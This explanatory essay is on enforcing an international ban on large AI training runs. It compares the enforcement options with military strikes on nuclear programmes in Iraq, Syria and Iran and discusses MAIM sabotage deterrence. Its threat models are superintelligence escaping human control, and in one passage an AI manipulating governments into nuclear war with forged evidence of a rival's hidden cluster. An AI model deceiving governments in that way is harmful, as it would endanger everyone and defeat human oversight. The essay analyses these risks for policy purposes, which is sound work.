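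The three-day figure also overstates how immediate the danger is. A run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty, but developers have already completed runs about 300 times larger without humans losing control to AI. At 40% of full speed, the hidden cluster would need about 2.4 years to match one of those runs, and even 100,000 chips would need 88 days. Unless the secret laboratory had far better algorithms than everyone else, other governments would probably have time to inspect and apply sanctions first. The drafters set a low limit to avoid depending on this margin.

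Some people who share the drafters' fears think the treaty leaves too many chips in the world. They worry about breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden result after deciding to break the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might take a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them. They would keep the chips so people can continue using current AI, and rely on strong verification and governments' willingness to act.

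Some proposals include ways to disable a data centre without bombing it. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Either would be far better than a missile strike, but the switches would work only on declared chips, and the licences only on chips made after the rule began, so a government planning to cheat would hide older chips that had neither.

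### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Both drafts appeal to Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". Lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike first. In 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an attack was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

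Many governments and lawyers accept pre-emptive force under roughly those conditions, when an attack is about to happen. Others read Article 51 literally and say a state must wait for the attack to begin. The International Court of Justice has avoided settling the question.

Preventive force, which is used against a threat that may arise later, has much less support. The United States argued for a looser definition of imminence in its 2002 National Security Strategy, because terrorists and hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without warning. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general answered in 2004 that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take it to the Security Council, because allowing one state to attack on its own judgement would mean allowing every state to do so.

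A training run doesn't fit well into any of these categories. The developers are not attacking anyone and may sincerely believe their system will be safe. The harm might come months after the run ends, or never. The drafts call the actions they propose pre-emptive, but most are preventive, because they would be triggered by an imminent forbidden activity rather than by an imminent attack, which is the traditional test for pre-emption.

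A better argument for using force is that it may be the last chance to stop the threat. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that judgments of imminence should consider whether the threatened state would get another opportunity to act. He was writing about terrorists, but if nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last opportunity would come before its training finished. The argument depends on good evidence that the particular run would produce a superintelligence, and hardly anyone believes that a run just over 10²⁴ FLOP would.

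Authorisation by the Security Council would be much safer legally. The council decides for itself what threatens the peace and does not have to wait for an armed attack. If the United States and China led an AI treaty together, only Russia, Britain and France could veto their request to attack, say, a North Korean data centre. The two countries could never get approval to attack a site in Russia or in each other's territory, because the target country could veto it.

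### Consent in advance

A state can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, so treaty members might be able to agree beforehand to attacks on themselves. The drafts try to do this by having members agree that a protective action that meets the conditions is not an act of aggression, and promise not to retaliate.

The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, similarly lets the union intervene in a member state in response to genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015, the union's security council approved a force of 5,000 to protect civilians in Burundi and threatened to use this power if the government refused to admit the force. Burundi's president said his country would fight the troops as invaders. The African Union's leaders dropped the plan the next month, even though Burundi had ratified the treaty.

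A government accused of hiding chips would probably behave like Burundi. It would say that this attack did not meet the conditions it had consented to, and that it was withdrawing its consent anyway. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and many lawyers think that no state can sign away its protection against unlawful force. Advance consent would still make it harder for other members to side with a government that had broken rules it had agreed to, especially one that had refused an inspection.

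States cannot sign a treaty that gives them the right to bomb a country that never consented to it. Both drafts nevertheless allow protective action against non-members and former members. For former members, they cite the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions were binding under the UN Charter, which applies to North Korea as a UN member, and they did not authorise a military attack. The example supports going to the Security Council, which the drafts treat as one option among several.

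Besides approving a single strike, the council could make the reporting of large AI clusters compulsory. It used this kind of power in 2004, when it required every state to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, whatever treaties the state had signed. A government that refused to follow the reporting rule would be defying the council, which would strengthen the treaty members' case if they later asked it to authorise force.

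Yudkowsky concedes that most agreements bind only their signatories and that a threat to strike an outsider is extraordinary. His precedent is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which the Security Council condemned. The book version also raises a question of fairness, because it lets members own large clusters and train models under supervision but forbids outsiders to do either. A poor country that had never joined could be attacked over a medical model that a member could have trained legally. The drafters would answer that the country can join, and that a superintelligence built there would endanger everyone else whether or not the country had signed.

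### The danger of nuclear war

The United States and China are the most likely violators with enough chips and expertise to matter, and both have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But it says that neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme.

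Americans can judge a proposal to threaten another country's AI projects with force by imagining the same threat made against them. If China's president declared that AI threatened everyone's survival and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face air strikes on Californian data centres, the American president would probably refuse, because giving in would invite more ultimatums. The government would more likely hide its data centres and speed up military research. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the world would have no less AI than before.

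Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats warn it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for its leaders. Even if it did, he thinks the allies would have been right to strike, because the alternative was to let one government wreck an arrangement that protected all life.

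A joint threat by two great powers against North Korea is more plausible than a threat between great powers, because a small state could not hope to defeat both. But it relies on North Korea's leaders staying calm while missiles hit their territory. They might think the strike was the start of an invasion and use their weapons before they lost them. A public statement that the attack was limited to one building might help, if they believed it.

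How much force a ban would need depends on how many governments believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. If nearly all of them did, few would want to build it, and sanctions or a chip embargo might stop the rest. But if most did not, they would see an attack on a data centre as ordinary aggression. Yudkowsky can reply that a single holdout is enough to cause the catastrophe. The threat of force makes most sense when that holdout is an isolated government defying a large and frightened coalition.

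The coalition might also prefer sabotage, which carries less risk of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that rival states will sabotage each other's projects even without a treaty and calls physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary".

### Mistakes and pretexts

Governments have attacked the wrong building before, as the United States apparently did at the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan. Even good detection methods would produce many false alarms, because forbidden data centres would be rare. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, two of which hide forbidden clusters. If their methods detect 90% of the forbidden clusters and wrongly flag 1% of the other buildings, they will flag about 12 buildings. A government that bombed all of them would hit about 10 buildings with no forbidden cluster.

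Challenge inspections are the drafters' main protection against this. An inspector who walks into a building can tell at once whether it is full of AI chips, though finding out what they compute takes longer. If the government refuses to let the inspector in, others will suspect a violation, but the refusal doesn't prove one. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for much of the 1990s, after it had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons. A government might also refuse because the site holds military secrets unrelated to AI training.

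Someone could also fake the evidence. Critics of the TIME article pointed out that an AI system already working against humans might try to start a nuclear war by convincing governments that a rival had a hidden cluster. A person might be able to do the same with forged shipping records and a few bribed informants. The drafts offer little protection against this, because their article on protective action does not define "credible evidence". A state that attacks must publicly identify the targets and the activities there, but it does not have to publish its proof.

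A government could use a real violation as an excuse to pursue other aims. The drafts forbid this, but earlier treaties have forbidden it too. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus, and each reserved the right to act alone if necessary, but only to restore what the treaty had established. In July 1974 the military government in Greece backed a coup on the island. Turkey cited the treaty and invaded. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey went on to occupy more than a third of Cyprus, and its troops are still there.

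The drafters' general answer is that a treaty cannot stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. If a frightened state will attack anyway, having agreed conditions and a review may be better than having neither. That is reasonable, but the drafts also authorise a single member to attack and ask everyone else not to treat the attack as a provocation, which could make it easier to justify at home.

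Requiring a vote before any attack on an unfinished site would remove much of this problem, and there would usually be time for one because construction takes months. This would work best under the book version, where a majority could approve the attack over the objection of the accused. Under the November version, the requirement would give the United States and China each a veto over attacks on their own data centres, which they would probably insist on before signing anyway.

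## Attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent. Governments have since used bombs, sabotage and one full invasion against suspected nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. All three countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The attackers judged the evidence themselves, and the UN Security Council never expressly authorised an attack for this purpose.

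A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a separate chemical plant has to extract it. Engineers usually enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which raises the share of uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. Attackers have therefore mostly aimed at reactors and centrifuge plants.

### The Osirak reactor

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and built it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq said the reactor was for science. The Israeli government of Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed Iraq would secretly use it to make plutonium for a bomb, although IAEA inspectors had visited in January 1981 and found nothing wrong. The reactor's approaching start-up triggered the attack. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Israel wanted to strike before the chain reaction began, because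 bombing a running reactor could have caused a meltdown.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in a couple of minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel ignored the resolution. The United States voted for the resolution and delayed delivery of some fighter jets to Israel for about two months.

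Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq had no plutonium reactor when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. With a bomb, Saddam Hussein might have deterred other countries from driving his army out. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. They also argue that French technicians or IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt, and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel.

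Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq released its leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run the new programme, which mainly tried to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets. The programme was very inefficient, but by the time of the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

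This weakens the claim that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb, because Iraq apparently had no organised weapons programme at the time. Saddam might still have started one without the strike, since he was at war with Iran and had plenty of money and ambition. Estimates of the strike's effect therefore range from a delay of several years to an acceleration. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that such attacks can push a programme into secrecy and give the attacker a false sense of security. That fits Iraq, where IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha through the 1980s without discovering the secret programme.

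### Inspections, bombing and invasion in Iraq

When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. The ceasefire let them go almost anywhere, and they needed that access because Iraq obstructed their work. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying electromagnets for uranium enrichment out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, Iraq held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme.

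The inspectors then had Al Atheer, the main bomb-design complex, demolished. By early 1994 they had shipped all of Iraq's known weapons-usable uranium out of the country. They eliminated much that the bombers had missed, although the threat of more bombing and a severe trade embargo helped make Iraq comply.

Iraq continued to obstruct inspections of its other weapons programmes. In December 1998 the chief UN weapons inspector, Richard Butler, reported that it was not cooperating. The United States and Britain responded to his report by bombing about 100 targets over four days, without a new Security Council vote. American officials estimated that this set back Iraq's missile programme by at least a year. The inspectors had left the country for their safety, and Iraq did not let them return for almost four years.

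During that gap, governments had to guess whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Bush administration claimed that it was, partly because Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that might serve as centrifuge parts. Another claim rested on documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger. Before the war, experts at the US Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

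Inspectors returned in November 2002. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had made 218 visits to 141 sites, and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He said that the Niger documents were not authentic and that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

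Intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, which probably made them too ready to believe the worst in 2002. The aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy could be used in rockets or centrifuges, and a hidden cluster of AI chips would be just as ambiguous.

### The Syrian reactor

In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a large building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. They showed a reactor much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium for its bombs. American analysts agreed that it was a reactor built with North Korean help, but they had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

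President George W. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and put diplomatic pressure on Syria. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, disagreed, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor started up. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had never admitted to having a reactor, and Israel's silence made it easier for him to avoid retaliating.

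Syria cleared away the wreckage and put up another building. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found traces of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

The strike on Syria is the best case for using force. The attackers had photographs, the programme depended on one building, and the strike did not start a war. Syria is not known to have built another reactor in the nineteen years since. It had relied on North Korean engineers and had far less expertise of its own than Iraq, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. The main harm was to the inspection system. ElBaradei complained that nobody had given his agency the evidence before the bombing, and his inspectors took almost four years to reach a conclusion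 that they might have reached by visiting the building while it was still standing.

### Sabotage and the 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002, when the country was building a centrifuge plant at Natanz. It later added a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow. IAEA inspectors had access to both plants until the strikes of June 2025. Iran says its programme is peaceful. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe Iran had a project to design a warhead but halted it in 2003.

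The United States and Israel first tried sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, took over the industrial controllers that ran the Natanz centrifuges. It changed the speed of the machines until some of them broke, while sending normal readings to the operators' screens. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the attack. Some American officials claimed that it delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered and kept growing. The worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, which let experts take it apart.

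In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and shut down around two-thirds of its centrifuges. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

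IAEA inspectors got daily access to the enrichment plants and could watch the workshops that made centrifuges. If Iran refused to open a suspicious site, a commission could demand access, and the process could take no more than 24 days. The United States and the Europeans had enough votes on the commission to win without Russia or China. Any government in the deal could also bring back UN sanctions by reporting a serious breach. A Security Council veto couldn't stop this, because the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

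Critics objected that the main limits on enrichment would expire after 10 to 15 years, and that 24 days would be long enough to hide small-scale work. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding them the following year. In February 2021 it ended the additional inspections, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%.

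Uranium enriched to 60% is most of the way to weapons grade, which is roughly 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, only 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that Iran could produce its first bomb's worth of uranium in a week or less. It added that inspectors might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed their access.

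### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing before they could go.

The board had asked Iran to correct its violations urgently but had not called for force. Israel and the United States decided on their own to attack, arguing that Iran was getting too close to being able to build a weapon. Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) notes that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The US director of national intelligence had also told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb, but Trump said she was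 wrong.

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its measure for one bomb, so this was enough for ten after further enrichment. No other state without nuclear weapons had produced such material. The stockpile was a sign of what Iran could do, but it didn't show that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

Israel lacked bombs heavy enough to reach Fordow, so the United States joined the campaign on 22 June. According to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, a satellite study by the Washington research centre CSIS, American aircraft dropped 12 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow in pairs, apparently aiming at ventilation shafts. They dropped two more on the underground plant at Natanz. American and Israeli strikes also hit more than two dozen buildings at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium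 into gas for the centrifuges and could turn it back into metal for a bomb. An Israeli ambassador said the campaign had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They did not destroy Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex that Iran was still building near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names it as a possible place to restart the centrifuge programme.

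#### How long a delay?

Estimates of the delay varied widely. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which Trump rejected, found that the strikes had set the programme back only a few months (Fortune, 2025). The Pentagon soon estimated one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", according to NewsNation's *US strikes set Iran’s nuclear program back years*.

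These figures may not all measure the same thing. A government can mean the time Iran needs to rebuild the destroyed plants, to enrich enough uranium at a small secret site for one bomb, or to make a warhead that fits on a missile. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that even before the attack, American analysts tended to estimate when Iran could have a deliverable weapon, while Israeli analysts tended to estimate when it could have a crude device. An official who wants to justify the strikes can choose the measure that gives the longest delay.

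Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to, and afterwards that it would take nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). By these estimates, the strikes added about six months. Both estimates count from a decision by Iran's leaders to build a bomb, so they don't predict when Iran would have one.

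### The missing uranium and the 2026 war

Until the bombing began, IAEA inspectors could visit every nuclear site that Iran had declared. They had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. They stopped work on 13 June 2025, and the agency withdrew them all by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In September the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran had taken no steps to carry out the deal by mid-November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Britain, France and Germany had by then used the 2015 agreement to bring back UN sanctions. When the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium on 20 November, Iran formally ended the Cairo deal. It had allowed some inspections at undamaged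 sites but none at the damaged ones.

The IAEA believes that about half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images in early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the agency and Western governments thought most of the material was intact.

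Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Preventing an Iranian bomb was one of several stated aims of this much larger war. The inspectors stopped work again.

IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists the damage to nuclear sites that was visible in satellite images. The entrance buildings at Natanz were damaged in early March, and a heavy water plant at Khondab was severely damaged later that month. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) suggests that the attackers may have hit the Natanz entrances to seal off the halls underneath. A structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear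 power plant, was also damaged. Grossi warned in March that he could not rule out a radiation release that would require evacuating large areas, according to IAEA (2026).

After two months of this war, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. American aircraft had concentrated on conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, said Iran's nuclear material was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops into the tunnels to get it.

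Some specialists think the attacks achieved more than these estimates suggest. In May the Institute for Science and International Security found that the strikes had badly disrupted the work of turning uranium into a weapon, as Vilches Arguello (2026) reported in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Its head, David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", meaning that killing experienced scientists makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that Iran can no longer protect its nuclear sites because its air defences are in ruins. If it tried to build a bomb, the United States could attack again.

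That would work only if the United States found out in time, and it now knows less than it did. In June, Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). As of mid-November, the IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the latest quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). It still did not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant was or whether it held any uranium (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

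The war has not ended, despite several ceasefires. Iran says it will not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. Oil then cost about $96 a barrel, up from $72 before the war, according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*.

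Under the 2015 agreement, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb, not counting any work on a warhead, and inspectors would probably have seen the attempt. The strikes left Iran nine months to a year away from a complete bomb, with almost no inspectors to detect an attempt. The agreement looks better on this measure, but its limits would have started to expire by now, and Iran might have used the money from lifted sanctions to prepare for their expiry. Supporters of the strikes can also say that Iran still has no bomb and, as far as anyone knows, no working enrichment plant.

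### How a data centre differs from a nuclear site

A reactor is large and hard to disguise, though Syria hid the shape of its reactor with false walls and a roof. A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide, because one that can enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year may need only a few hundred kilowatts of electricity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 10,000 kilowatts, so a data centre for the largest training runs should be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. A cluster of 100 chips, which draws about 100 kilowatts, would be at least as hard to find as the enrichment plant.

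A government could put its chips under a mountain, as Iran did with its centrifuges at Fordow. But the chips would need a lot of power and cooling, so an attacker could stop them by hitting the exposed power lines and cooling equipment. Israel hit the transformers and generators at Natanz in June 2025, and Grossi thought the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked many of the centrifuges, which spin extremely fast. Chips, though, would most likely survive a power cut and work again once engineers repaired the supply.

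A country's ability to rebuild depends on what it can make for itself. Iraq and Syria never replaced their foreign-supplied reactors. Iran makes its own centrifuges, and the IAEA has not been inside the workshops since February 2021. AI chips are more like the reactors than the centrifuges, because few companies can make advanced ones. Buildings are much easier to replace. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out an old factory in Memphis with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. Air strikes would therefore do the most lasting damage to a country that could not buy or make more chips, and China is steadily improving its ability to make them.

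Evidence against a data centre is weaker because data centres have so many civilian uses. Uranium enriched to 60% has very few peaceful uses, so measuring the enrichment level could by itself give inspectors important evidence. AI chips have thousands of lawful uses, and a government could run a forbidden project in the same building that stores a hospital's records or processes a bank's payments. Bombing that building would not spread radiation, but people unconnected to the project might lose services they relied on.

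The biggest difference between a nuclear programme and an AI training run is that a trained model can be copied. Iran can move its 440 kilograms of uranium around, but it would need months of work in a centrifuge plant to double that amount. If inspectors recovered all the uranium, they could weigh it and compare the total with their records, but they could never be sure that they had found every copy of a model.

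Even a successful attack might not satisfy the drafters of the AI treaty, who write in *If Anyone Builds It* that a superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Force has mostly delayed nuclear programmes, and governments could accept delay because a first nuclear bomb would be terrible news but would not end humanity. Delaying AI would still be valuable if researchers used the time to make it safe, but the attackers would have to keep finding new projects and striking them in time, perhaps for decades.

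### Why nuclear-armed states have escaped such attacks

No state has carried out a comparable campaign against the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in February 1991, when the two countries were already in conflict, but missed. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys cases in which governments bombed nuclear sites or considered doing so, and describes attacks as relatively rare.

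Several governments considered attacking a nuclear programme and decided against it. American officials studied a strike on China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they attacked Chinese nuclear sites. China then had a small arsenal, but the Soviet Union could not be certain of destroying all of it, and a single surviving bomb might have destroyed a Soviet city.

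The United States came close to bombing North Korea's reactor complex in 1994, when North Korea may already have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korean artillery within range of Seoul probably did more than the plutonium to deter an attack, since American commanders expected a war to cause enormous casualties. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no American president has attacked its nuclear sites since.

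Attacks on nuclear programmes are usually meant to stop a state from getting the bomb, so attacking a state that already has it also comes too late. But a country could have hundreds of nuclear weapons and still be years from superintelligence, so a state seeking to enforce an AI ban would have a reason to strike and would face the full risk of retaliation.

Iran was bombed even though it had stopped short of building a nuclear weapon, while North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has not been bombed. If states enforced an AI ban with air strikes, a government that wanted to break it would therefore have a strong reason to acquire nuclear weapons first.

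Covert action is a less dangerous option. In 2015 Reuters reported that the United States had tried to attack North Korea's nuclear programme with a version of the Stuxnet worm about five years earlier. The attempt failed because American agents could not get the worm onto the programme's isolated computers, but it did not start a war.

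## Deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

Secret sabotage, like the attempt on North Korea's nuclear programme, can't deter a government that doesn't expect it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to expect sabotage of their AI projects. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when their paper came out in March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will hold back from building superintelligence if each knows that its rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would have fired back.

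### Why rivals would attack each other's projects

That September, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the proposal's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They begin with states' fear of being dominated. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including defences that made other countries' nuclear missiles useless. Promises from American officials to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the developers lost control of it, their rivals and even their allies would also be in danger.

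They think the most likely way to get such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A country that was only a few months ahead when this started might soon be far ahead.

Rivals would also have the means to interfere. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. The chips come from a fragile supply chain, and in 2025 most laboratories were poorly protected against foreign spies. A government that expects to lose such an expensive project just before it succeeds has less reason to start.

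A government that doesn't believe AI will kill everyone may still accept this reasoning because it fears a rival's weapons, so MAIM could attract wider support than the draft treaty.

### From spying to missiles

Under the proposal, states would escalate gradually, giving the target a chance to back down before any physical attack. States would start by spying on each other's laboratories. If they found a dangerous project, they could secretly sabotage it, for instance by corrupting a training run. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

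In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes that a government could also assassinate leading AI researchers or hire local criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables. His most extreme example is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the more severe methods.

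Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation to seek dominance. Later they might accept inspections, to prevent attacks on sites that only ran chatbots.

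There is a precedent for deliberately leaving an expensive site open to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The United States left that treaty in 2002 because it wanted the defences, so a state may not accept vulnerability forever. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from 2025, lists unsolved questions of this kind, including how to expose AI projects to sabotage "by the right actors" and whether a state could show in advance that its retaliation would hit only data centres and spare cities.

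MAIM gives different answers from the draft treaty on what a ban forbids and how states enforce it:

| | Draft AI treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, undeclared clusters and some research | Whatever a rival considers a bid for dominance |
| Who checks | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Each state's own spies, with inspections later if rivals agree |
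| What triggers action | A breach of the treaty | Each state's own judgement |
| Who acts | The council or individual members | Any state that feels threatened |

MAIM and the draft treaty are most alike on the use of force, since both let a single state decide to attack. But the treaty's members would have agreed to this beforehand, whereas no state consents to MAIM. An early RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), called MAIM's threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence could be committing an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. International law currently supports RAND's position, because a training run is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger, and remark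 that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

### Watching a rival's laboratories

A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China would not see each other's work clearly enough. Intelligence agencies would count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and model designs. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less hardware than its American rivals. The important work may also be spread across a dozen or more companies, one of which could make and use a breakthrough before foreign analysts understood what had happened.

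Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, take this for a push towards superintelligence and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and let China get ahead unopposed. He expects the fear of missing something to push both governments towards attacking early. Each would suspect that the other was about to attack and would want to strike first.

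Spying could add to the tension. An agent monitoring a laboratory can also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government can feed the agent false information to make the project look less advanced than it is.

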